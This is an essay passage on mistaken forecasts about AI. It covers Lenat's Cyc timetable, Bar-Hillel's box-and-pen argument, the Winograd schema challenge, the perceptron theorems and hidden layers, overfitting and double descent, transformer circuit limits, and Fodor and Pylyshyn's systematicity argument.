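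Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan had three stages. First, people would write in a broad base of knowledge by hand. Once Cyc knew enough, it would learn faster by reading than from its programmers. When it had caught up with what humanity knows, it would do its own research. They expected the shift from hand-coding to reading because they believed that a learner understands new facts by attaching them to old ones, so a program that knows little learns slowly. Lenat's earlier discovery program AM began with about 100 mathematical concepts and produced hundreds of surprises, but both it and another of his programs, Eurisko, eventually stalled. He blamed their small stock of knowledge. He and Feigenbaum therefore thought hand-coding was unavoidable. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of colleagues who hoped for a more elegant method.

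Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated the knowledge needed at about a million frames and supported this with rough calculations. A one-volume encyclopedia has 30,000 articles, which at 30 frames each makes 900,000 frames. Marvin Minsky estimated that people store about four long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which makes 800,000 over 200,000 hours. Estimates based on the brain's neurons and synapses were much larger, but Lenat and Feigenbaum set these aside because nobody knew how the brain stores memories.

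Their timetable was that the hand-coding and the reading might each take about a decade, producing a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge in about 2004. In 1990, Lenat and Guha argued in *CYC*, a midterm report, that the project might conclude within another five years. Five years later, Lenat wrote that the system was moving towards the point where it could learn by reading. Liu wrote in *Cyc*, an essay presented as an obituary for the project, that the system still hadn't reached intellectual maturity after 40 years.

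| | Lenat and Feigenbaum's estimate | Lenat's report of 1995 | Liu's totals after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 1 million frames | About 1 million hand-written rules | 30 million rules |
| Labour | About 200 person-years | About 100 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | Not given | $200 million |

As the middle column shows, the team had written about a million rules after 11 years, with half the expected labour. A frame usually holds several facts, so this was less knowledge than a million frames, but Lenat and Feigenbaum had thought that 20 to 50 per cent of the full million might be enough. The forecast was therefore roughly right about the work of entering knowledge, but wrong about how much knowledge the system would need, since even 30 million rules were not enough.

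Cyc did find some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a company using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies and to justify each choice with a chain of reasoning. But the job required people to add new information to the knowledge base. Outsiders have struggled to judge how far the system got, which Liu blames on the secrecy of Lenat's company. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it.

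Lenat was less confident than the timetable suggests. The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him speaking of a "2-10% chance" of dramatically affecting the way the world works. He and Feigenbaum also ranked their claims by strength. They saw overwhelming evidence for the knowledge principle, a moderate basis for the three-stage plan, and only suggestive evidence that anyone could complete it before 2000. Because Lenat stated these doubts, the failure of the weakest claims does not show that he was seriously overconfident, although the repeated announcements that the transition was near are harder to excuse.

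### Bar-Hillel's box and pen

Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, made the opposite forecast. By his own account, in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on the subject. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) judged that the field's main goal, fully automatic translation as good as a qualified translator's, was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Its appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, bases the argument on one short sentence.

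Bar-Hillel gave the example of a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story ends, "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or a playpen, every reader chooses the playpen, because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make this choice. Grammar doesn't help, since the sentence has the same structure on either reading. Associations between words can mislead, because a program that takes "inkstand" as a sign of the writing instrument will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but get "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

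Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum launched much of the research, thought that a machine could determine the meaning of a word by examining enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who use their knowledge of the world to interpret those words.

When Bar-Hillel put this to his colleagues, they asked why nobody could give the machine the knowledge as well. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, and that this was "utterly chimerical" because a person knows, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. He accepted that a machine might infer such facts instead of storing them, but he knew of no serious proposal for making it draw the right inferences at the right time.

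Lenat and Feigenbaum used the same box-and-pen example 27 years later to argue that somebody should build the encyclopedia. They answered the problem of infinity by arguing that a million stored entries form about a trillion pairs, each of which could yield an inference, so a finite store could support an enormous number of conclusions. Both sides agreed on what a translator has to know, but they disagreed about whether people could supply it.

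Elsewhere in the 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel wrote that only machines able to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", could ever translate consistently well, which is a more careful position than "no imaginable program" suggests. But Bar-Hillel (1962), in *The Future of Machine Translation*, dismissed speculation about learning machines as premature at best and reckless fantasy at worst. He also saw no prospect that computers would revolutionize translation.

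Neural networks that learned from text, an approach Bar-Hillel dismissed, now easily recognize that "pen" means a playpen in his example, and people read unedited machine translations every day. His practical advice has held up better. He recommended that machines and human editors work together, and translators still check machine output where a mistake would be expensive, as in a contract. He also warned that smooth, grammatical output would hide errors from readers, a familiar problem with neural translation.

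### The Winograd schema challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machine understanding with ambiguities of this kind. He named the test after Winograd, whose sentence about the councilmen and the permit was the model. The best-known item pairs the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" with the question "What is too large?" A reader answers "the trophy", because a thing fails to fit when it is bigger than its container. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes to "the suitcase".

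A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this, which differ by a word or two and have opposite answers. The pairing is meant to defeat shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" both times and be right once. Any other rule that ignores the changed word will also be right once per pair, so if the examiners choose one sentence from each pair at random, a program using such a rule can expect to score 50 per cent.

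A program could still use the changed word itself as a shortcut, which Levesque's conditions were also meant to exclude. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of pairs that break these conditions. One is "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so [fast/slow]", which fails because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in print. In another, women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, which is too easy because pills cannot be pregnant.

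At first the test looked as hard as its designers had hoped. According to the organisers' page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, four teams entered the only contest, in July 2016. The best scored 58 per cent on a preliminary round of pronoun problems, and nobody won a prize. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 sentences, and another reached 90.1 per cent that November. Developers had first trained these models on large amounts of ordinary text and then on problems resembling the schemas.

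A language model needs no rule about containers to attempt a schema. In one common method, a researcher replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn and compares how probable the model makes the words that follow. For a candidate c, the score is

S(c) = Σ log P(wᵢ | the preceding words, with c in place of the pronoun),

where the wᵢ are the words after c. If "is too large" is more probable after "because the trophy" than after "because the suitcase", the model's answer is the trophy.

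Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the challenge's designers, concluded that solving schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence". They conceded that several people had warned them. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to one of them, Ernest Davis, that the challenge would attract ultra-clever brute-force techniques that didn't address the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student would probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan, the paper's first author, was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

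There is some evidence that models had seen some of the test sentences in training. Many of the sentences had been online for years, and one large collection of training text contains 58.2 per cent of the full set. To make the test harder, researchers built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems filtered to remove statistical clues to the answers. People scored 94 per cent on it. The best model at first scored 79.1 per cent, but by 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent.

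*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reworded WinoGrande problems so that the missing word came last. Rewording a sentence should make little difference to a model that understands it, but every model tested did worse on the reworded versions. The largest Llama 2 model fell from 78 to 70 per cent. The paper also found that memorisation explained very little of the models' performance on the original problems.

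This is a weakness, but the experiment changed the scoring as well as the wording. The researchers scored the words after each candidate in the original sentences, but scored the candidate itself in the reworded ones, which may favour the more common word. Gemma 2 27B also scored only 66 per cent on the original problems in this set-up, while its developers had reported 83.7. The models tested were openly available ones from 2022 to 2024, well behind the best systems of late 2026. The drop shows that those models were fragile under this method, but it is weaker evidence about whether newer models have common sense.

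### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The failed premise was that people must write the knowledge into the system. Nobody gave these networks a rule about trophies and suitcases. They acquired whatever they use to answer through training, which adjusted their parameters to predict text.

Lenat thought this could not happen because the facts that Cyc needed, such as that people must be awake to eat, are so obvious that nobody prints them, even in books for children. He wrote in 1995 that statistics and word frequencies do not settle which "pen" a writer means. But ordinary text contains indirect evidence of unstated facts. People rarely write that playpens are bigger than toy boxes, but they do write about lifting toddlers out of playpens and clipping pens into shirt pockets. A network predicting millions of such sentences will do better if its parameters reflect the sizes of things.

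The claim that learning needs a large hand-written base failed for a related reason. Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that human babies seem to be a counterexample, and replied that evolution has prepared the brain to learn. Language models have no such preparation beyond their general design, since developers start them with random parameters. Training on far more text than any person could read makes up for this. Lenat's evidence came from programs that began with a few hundred concepts and rules, and he could not observe what a learner would do with billions of sentences.

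The knowledge principle itself has held up fairly well. Language models are competent in so many fields partly because they have absorbed so much about them, and Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that breadth would matter. Their separate claim that much of this knowledge has to be explicit was wrong. A defender of Cyc can still point out that people can inspect its rules, while nobody can simply read a fact out of a network's parameters and correct it.

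The remaining reply is that the networks passed the tests without the kind of common sense the tests were meant to detect. For the models of 2019 this is plausible, since their developers had trained them on similar problems and they could do little else. It is less plausible for later models, which can also explain their answers, as the computer scientist Charles Ortiz suggested in 2013 that contestants should have to do. An explanation is weaker evidence than Ortiz probably hoped, because a model can produce a good one that does not reflect how it chose the answer. (Whether a system trained only on text can understand anything is a separate argument.)

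The forecasts were wrong even if the reply is correct. Bar-Hillel predicted that machines would translate badly, so a correct translation counts against his prediction whether or not the machine understood the text. Levesque expected that statistical shortcuts would not pass his test. If the models passed by using shortcuts, he was wrong about the test. If they did not use shortcuts, training on the statistics of text had given them some of the common sense that he thought such training could not supply.

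## Theorems about neural networks read as limits on the whole approach

Minsky and Papert (1969) proved in *Perceptrons* that a simple type of neural network cannot perform certain simple tasks. Their proofs are correct, but many AI researchers wrongly took them to mean that neural networks in general were a dead end. This belief was almost two decades old when Lenat and Feigenbaum dismissed the wish for a bigger neural network in 1987. Researchers later made a similar mistake when they concluded from theorems about learning from data that very large networks would memorise their training examples and learn nothing useful.

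### What a perceptron cannot compute

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. His first machine, the Mark 1, had a "retina" of 400 light sensors in a square grid. Behind it were 512 association units, each of which received signals from up to 40 sensors and switched on or off by a fixed rule. Output units then weighed the evidence. If φᵢ(X) is 1 when association unit i is on for the picture X, and 0 when it is off, then for each output unit

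output = 1 if w₁φ₁(X) + w₂φ₂(X) + … + wₙφₙ(X) > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Training changes only the weights wᵢ and the threshold θ. Rosenblatt proved that if some values of these classify every training picture correctly, his procedure will find such values after a finite number of corrections. For some sets of training pictures, no such values exist.

The standard example is exclusive-or, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. If a single unit could compute this directly from the inputs, its weights and threshold would satisfy four inequalities:

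1. 0 ≤ θ (both inputs off, output off)
2. w₁ > θ (only the first input on, output on)
3. w₂ > θ (only the second input on, output on)
4. w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ (both inputs on, output off)

Adding inequalities 2 and 3 gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts inequality 4. Therefore no training procedure can find weights that work, because none exist.

An engineer could solve this problem by adding an association unit that computes exclusive-or itself. But a perceptron with unrestricted association units can compute anything, so it has no limits to prove. Minsky and Papert therefore limited how many points on the retina each association unit could receive signals from. They called the largest number of points connected to any one unit the perceptron's order.

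Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, which is whether an odd number of points are on. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity on a retina of n points only if at least one association unit receives signals from all n. Parity depends only on how many points are on, so if some weights compute it, averaging them over every rearrangement of the points gives weights that also compute it. With these averaged weights, the weighted sum is a polynomial in m, the number of points that are on. If no association unit receives signals from more than k points, the polynomial has degree at most k. Parity changes at each step as m goes from 0 to n, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

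They proved a similar result for connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. In the simplest version, each association unit covers only a small circle of the retina, and the figure is too long for any circle to reach both ends. They found a figure in two pieces that becomes one piece if you redraw either end alone, but stays in two if you redraw both. The effects of the two changes on the weighted sum add up, so the four inequalities for exclusive-or apply again and the perceptron must get at least one of the four figures wrong.

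### Hidden units and the "sterile" extension

Adding one hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output, removes the limit on exclusive-or. This unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. The inputs also connect directly to the output unit, with weights of 1, and the output unit's threshold is 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total reaching the output unit | Output |
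|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

More layers solve parity in the same way. A network can compute exclusive-or on pairs of points, then on pairs of the results, and so on. For 1,024 points this takes ten rounds, and no unit receives more than three signals. The parity theorem doesn't apply because it covers only networks with a single layer of association units.

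Researchers knew well before 1969 that single-layer networks were limited. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins that used exclusive-or to illustrate these limits and noted that networks with more layers could compute any logical function. Those networks were difficult to train because nobody had a reliable way to work out which hidden units were responsible for a wrong output. Bernard Widrow, who led a neural network group at Stanford, told Olazaran that his team "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded".

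Minsky and Papert wrote only a few sentences about networks with many layers. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, would carry over to these networks. They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and acknowledged that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. It was certainly a bad one, but unlike many of the people who repeated it, Minsky and Papert had labelled it as intuition and invited others to refute it.

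The judgement seems to have rested on an auxiliary assumption that any useful way to train many layers would come with a guarantee like Rosenblatt's. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, has no such guarantee. It can end with poor weights, but in practice it usually finds good ones. It replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The chain rule of calculus then gives each weight's effect on the error, layer by layer, starting at the output.

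Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, noted that one of the new networks had needed 2,232 training trials to learn exclusive-or, and asked whether this was smart or stupid. He complained that the published demonstrations were all toy problems, with no analysis showing that performance would hold up at realistic sizes, and he warned that networks "scale very badly". His complaint about the evidence was fair at the time, but his forecast was wrong, as GPT-3 and its successors demonstrate. The forecast resembled an observation in the 1969 book that perceptrons did well on very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones, and that making them bigger seldom helped much. That observation was accurate, but the machines it described mostly had a single trainable layer.

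In a recorded interview, Minsky blamed a "false rumor" for the belief that new training methods had overcome the limits. He had a point about parity. Parity on many inputs is very hard to learn with ordinary training, because a network that takes account of all the inputs but one still does no better than chance. Few useful tasks are like this. A photograph of a cat still looks like a cat if most of its pixels are changed slightly or some are hidden. In a related reply in 1970, Rosenblatt's colleague David Block said that people can't tell whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either.

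### Rosenblatt's claims and the decline of the field

Rosenblatt had made poor forecasts too. In July 1958 the US Navy, which funded his work, presented the perceptron to the press. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt told the paper that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that instant speech translation was then only one more step away, though a difficult one. The demonstration was a simulation that learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and it was correct 97 times out of 100. Olazaran points out that it could not have told squares from triangles if both had appeared on either side at random, because it measured similarity by how much two figures overlapped on its retina.

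Some of the exaggeration came from the newspapers, which Rosenblatt compared to "happy bloodhounds". His 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems and described separating a figure from its background as one of the most baffling. But in 1959 he had also written that the perceptron was the first machine capable of having original ideas. Networks with many layers now recognise faces and translate speech, so he was right about what neural networks would eventually do but badly wrong about how close he was. Minsky and Papert thought that, on balance, the solemn experts who complained about exaggerated claims had been much more in the wrong than the enthusiasts.

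Neural network research was already in crisis by 1965 or 1966, according to Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved. Widrow's group had moved on to adaptive filters, where their training rule for neural networks proved very useful for antennas and telephone lines. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding and switched to symbolic AI, starting the project that built Shakey. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until his death in 1971 but failed to get large grants. *Perceptrons* is usually said to have killed the research, but it was published in 1969, so it can't have started this decline. Minsky had, however, been making some of its arguments at conferences since the late 1950s.

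The book probably did more to keep people from returning. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". Papert, however, wrote that more than half of the book's findings favour the perceptron, and that a culture of looking for one mechanism for everything led AI researchers to treat the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad. He also admitted to some hostility, and to wanting to keep funding and effort away from applications he considered misleading. Papert was writing in 1988, when neural networks were popular again and he had a reason to play down the book's role. In 1981 Minsky could still treat it as a victory.

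Widrow complained that the book defined perceptrons "sufficiently narrowly so that they could prove that it couldn't do anything". Olazaran agrees that the theorems did not logically justify rejecting the whole approach, and he attributes the rejection to the authors' rhetoric and the greater power of symbolic AI. He is right about the logic but understates a technical reason for pessimism. Three capable groups had tried to train networks with several layers, and none had found a satisfactory method. Giving up on neural networks in 1969 for that reason was a reasonable bet, but it was a mistake to think the theorems had proved that the whole approach would fail.

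### Why large networks were expected to overfit

Once researchers could train networks with several layers, they had a new statistical reason to keep the networks small, which was the risk of overfitting. A model overfits when it matches the accidents of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Suppose an agronomist plots the harvest from ten fields against the amount of fertiliser on each. A straight line may miss a real curve. A polynomial with ten coefficients will pass exactly through all ten points, but it may swing wildly between them, and ten other fields would have given her a very different curve.

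Statisticians describe this as a trade-off between bias and variance. For squared error,

expected error on new examples = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the gap between the true value and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one training set to another, and noise is the random variation in the data that no model could predict. Extra parameters usually reduce bias and increase variance, so as parameters are added, the error on new examples should fall and then rise in a U-shaped curve. A network with more parameters than training examples should be far up the right-hand side of that curve.

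Capacity bounds turned this reasoning into theorems. Capacity is a measure of how many different patterns a class of models can fit. One version, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples to which the class can assign labels in every possible way. Another, Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class can match random labels. If each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin, and each model h assigns +1 or −1 to example xᵢ, then

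R = the average, over the coin tosses, of the maximum over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ).

With high probability, the error rate on new examples is at most the training error plus R, plus a small term that shrinks as the number of training examples n grows. If the class can fit almost any set of labels, R is close to 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the error rate will not be much above 100 per cent, which is true of any error rate.

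### Networks that can memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) that ordinary image-recognition networks are in this position. They trained each network twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories with 50,000 training images. They used the correct labels once and randomly assigned labels once, with the same training settings. The networks in the table were trained without regularisation, meaning techniques meant to prevent overfitting, such as penalties on large weights.

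| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy after training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

Every network trained on random labels scored about 10 per cent on the test images, because the labels had no relation to the images. The Inception network, which had 33 parameters for every training image, could memorise 50,000 random labels, but when trained on the true labels it classified most new photographs correctly. Regularisation raised its test accuracy only to 89.05 per cent, so it can't be the main reason the network did well. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a bigger version of Inception reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on about a million random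 labels in 1,000 categories.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out why the networks' good generalisation is a problem for the classical explanation. The networks matched random labels in training, which a simple class of models could not have done, so they belong to a very flexible class. This counts against the defence that they are effectively simple despite their many parameters.

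### Double descent

The U-shaped curve was also incomplete. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described what they called double descent, in which the error on new examples falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as a model gains parameters. The peak comes where the model can only just fit its training set. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) notes that Manfred Opper had observed similar behaviour as early as 1995, so some evidence against the simple U existed while many researchers still relied on it.

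Later experiments found the effect in modern networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) presents one with ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes through the data. The experimenters deliberately mislabelled 15 per cent of the training examples, which makes the peak easier to see.

The same thing happens in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose a prediction is a weighted sum of 100 independent random inputs, and training chooses the smallest weights that best fit n examples. Suppose also that the squares of the true weights add up to 1 and the noise has variance 0.1. The expected error beyond the noise is then (1 − n/100) + 0.1n/(99 − n) when n is below 99, and 10/(n − 101) when n is above 101.

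| Training examples | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error beyond the noise | 0.91 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 9.82 | 10.00 | 1.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Always guessing zero would give an error of 1. With 50 examples, half the number of weights, the model does better than that, although by the usual rule it should overfit badly. With 98 examples, it does about ten times worse than guessing zero. Near 100 examples, very few choices of weights fit the data, and fitting the noise requires huge weights. With 50, many choices fit, and the smallest is fairly sensible. Zhang and colleagues point out that for linear models, standard gradient training finds such small weights even when nothing in the training objective favors them.

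Double descent is the wrong explanation for the success of language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that the effect generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because techniques such as stopping training early remove it. The original worry was about models with more parameters than training examples, and language models may not meet that condition. GPT-3's developers trained it on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, which is more than one for each of its parameters.

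### Whether the older theory was wrong

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) replies to Zhang and colleagues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He concedes that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not explain the results. But other theorems, some decades old, depend on which model training chooses rather than on every model the network could represent.

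Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150 with larger penalties on the coefficients of higher powers. The model fits a straight line when the data lie on one, because higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. It can still fit every point when the data are pure noise. Wilson calls a preference like this a soft inductive bias. He argues that a standard 2006 textbook recommended polynomials of intermediate degree only because it penalized all the coefficients equally.

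One of the theorems he relies on gives each possible model h a weight P(h) before anyone looks at the data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

A natural choice is to give more weight to models that a computer can store in a smaller file, so that a model that compresses to C bits has a weight of roughly 2^(−C). The small Inception network has 1,649,402 parameters, which take up 52.8 million bits at 32 bits each. With 50,000 examples, the square root is about 19, which limits the error rate only to 1,900 per cent and is therefore uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. If somebody could compress the trained network to 36,000 bits while it still fitted the training images, the guarantee would be about 50 per cent, much better than the 90 per cent error rate of random guessing.

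A network that has memorised random labels cannot be compressed that far, because the labels alone contain about 166,000 bits of information. At that size, the theorem's upper bound on the error rate is above 100 per cent. The theorem can therefore distinguish a network that learned something from one that memorised, which Rademacher complexity cannot do.

Wilson is right that sound theory never implied that large networks must fail. A capacity bound is an upper limit on error, so a very high bound fails to guarantee good performance but is no evidence that performance will be bad. Researchers who forecast overfitting also assumed that the error would be near the limit. However, the better theorems would have been little help to a forecaster in 1995. To get a useful bound from them, she would have had to train the large network and then compress it, in this case about 1,500-fold, and by then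 she could simply have tested it on new images.

### The worry about local minima

Many researchers in the 1990s also doubted that training could find good parameters in a large network. Training changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the error, so it might stop at a local minimum, where no small step reduces the error further, even if much better parameters exist elsewhere. The random-label experiments are strong evidence against this concern. Zhang and colleagues found that training reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy even on labels with no pattern, and took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels.

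People probably worried about traps because they were imagining ordinary hills, where there are only two horizontal directions and dips are common. A network has a direction for each parameter, and a flat point is a trap only if the surface rises in all of them. If each direction at a flat point were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, about one flat point in a million would be a trap in a network with 20 parameters, and practically none would be in a network with a million. Real directions are not independent, so this is only an illustration. Small networks do sometimes get stuck, and the small AlexNet failed to learn the random labels when the experimenters added a penalty on large weights. But increasing the size of networks seems mostly to have reduced the problem, not worsened it as people had feared.

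### Transformers and intermediate steps

Theorists have since proved limits on the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3) before it produces the next piece of text. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that if the transformer stores its numbers with limited precision, a circuit with a fixed number of layers of threshold units can reproduce any such pass. Each threshold unit works like the output unit of a perceptron.

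Such a circuit can compute parity, but it probably can't solve some other simple problems. One is to report the final order of five numbered cups after a long list of swaps, which a person can do by following the swaps one at a time. If a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, no transformer can do this in a single pass for lists of every length. A large one might manage 20 swaps, but it would fail at some length because its number of layers stays the same as the list grows.

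The limit disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate steps, because everything it writes becomes part of its input for the next pass. After each swap it can write out the new order of the cups, so the next step requires only that order and one more instruction. A list of 1,000 swaps then takes 1,000 easy steps. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that if the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

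A forecaster who read the single-pass theorem as a limit on language models would therefore have repeated the mistake that readers of *Perceptrons* made about hidden layers. Developers now routinely train models to write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The positive theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Widrow had been unable to overcome this same difficulty, but it was less of an obstacle for transformers because developers already had backpropagation and could train the models on worked solutions and reward them for correct answers.

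## The claim that thought and language need built-in symbolic structure

Threshold units can form any logic circuit, so a large enough neural network can copy any digital computer, including one that runs a symbolic program. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn accepted this but argued that networks could account for human thought only by copying a symbolic program. Their argument was about human minds, but it became one of the best-known reasons for expecting networks trained on examples to do badly at language and reasoning.

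### The argument from systematicity

Someone who learns English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers do not have gaps like this. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and their argument from it has four premises:

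1. Thought is systematic too. People understand a sentence by thinking the thought it expresses, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John.
2. A theory of the mind has to explain why this is always so. It should rule out "punctate" minds, which could think 74 unrelated thoughts and nothing else.
3. Symbolic theories explain it. If a thought is an expression built from symbols for John, loving and Mary, a mind that can build one arrangement already has the parts and rules for the other.
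4. Network theories do not explain it. A network can represent "John loves Mary" with a single unit, and having that unit does not require it to have another for "Mary loves John".

Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, whatever the brain's wiring looks like. They made the same argument about reasoning. People who can infer that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also infer it from a longer list of names, but a neural network could have the units for one inference and lack those for the other.

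The claim that thought is systematic is fairly secure, although Fodor and Pylyshyn admitted that nobody knows exactly how systematic natural languages are. Idioms are an exception, since knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't tell you that a man who kicked the bucket has died. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa suggests in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments* (2020) that such exceptions do little to weaken the argument. The challenge is to explain why thought is as systematic as it is, and there is no reason to expect any systematicity in a mind with a separate symbol for each thought.

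The claim about networks is weaker. It is true of networks that give each thought its own unit, but a network can also represent a sentence as a pattern across many units that carries information about the sentence's parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes work of this kind from 1990. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that the same network could just as easily learn to recognise "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", so any systematicity would be a lucky accident.

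### Symbolic programs with gaps

Aizawa pointed out that symbolic systems have the same problem. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his example. A machine has symbols for John, Mary, Jane, loving, hating and fearing. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reversed sentences. Each sentence gets its meaning from its parts and their arrangement, but the machine can't represent Mary loving John even though it can represent John loving Mary.

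A programmer could add a rule that fills the gaps, but that rule would then be the explanation. Aizawa compares this to the astronomy of Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre and had to add a special assumption to explain why Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. This fact follows directly from Copernicus's theory, because both planets orbit closer to the Sun than we do. Aizawa concludes in *The Systematicity of Inference* (2003) that symbolic and network theories both rely on arbitrary extra hypotheses.

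Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, defend the symbolic side. They accept that someone could write a program with gaps, but argue that it would be more complicated than one without them, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. This is reasonable, but something similar may be true of networks. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that a language with only four sentences is easiest to store as a list. But a language with 1,000 names and 100 verbs has 100 million sentences of the form "John loves Mary", and a network with far fewer parameters than that cannot store them separately. To predict such sentences well, it has to reuse what it has learned about each name and verb.

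### From a theory of minds to a forecast about machines

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote that they had "no objection at all" to networks as a description of how the brain carries out symbolic processes. They did not predict that networks would never be able to use language. Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that the original debate was about explaining systematicity, and that everyone in it agreed a network could behave systematically.

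The argument yields a forecast about machines only if we also assume that training a network on examples will not make it systematic unless its designers build in symbolic structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn came close to asserting this. They suggested that networks might be good for drawing statistical inferences, but doubted that much of cognition consists of such inferences.

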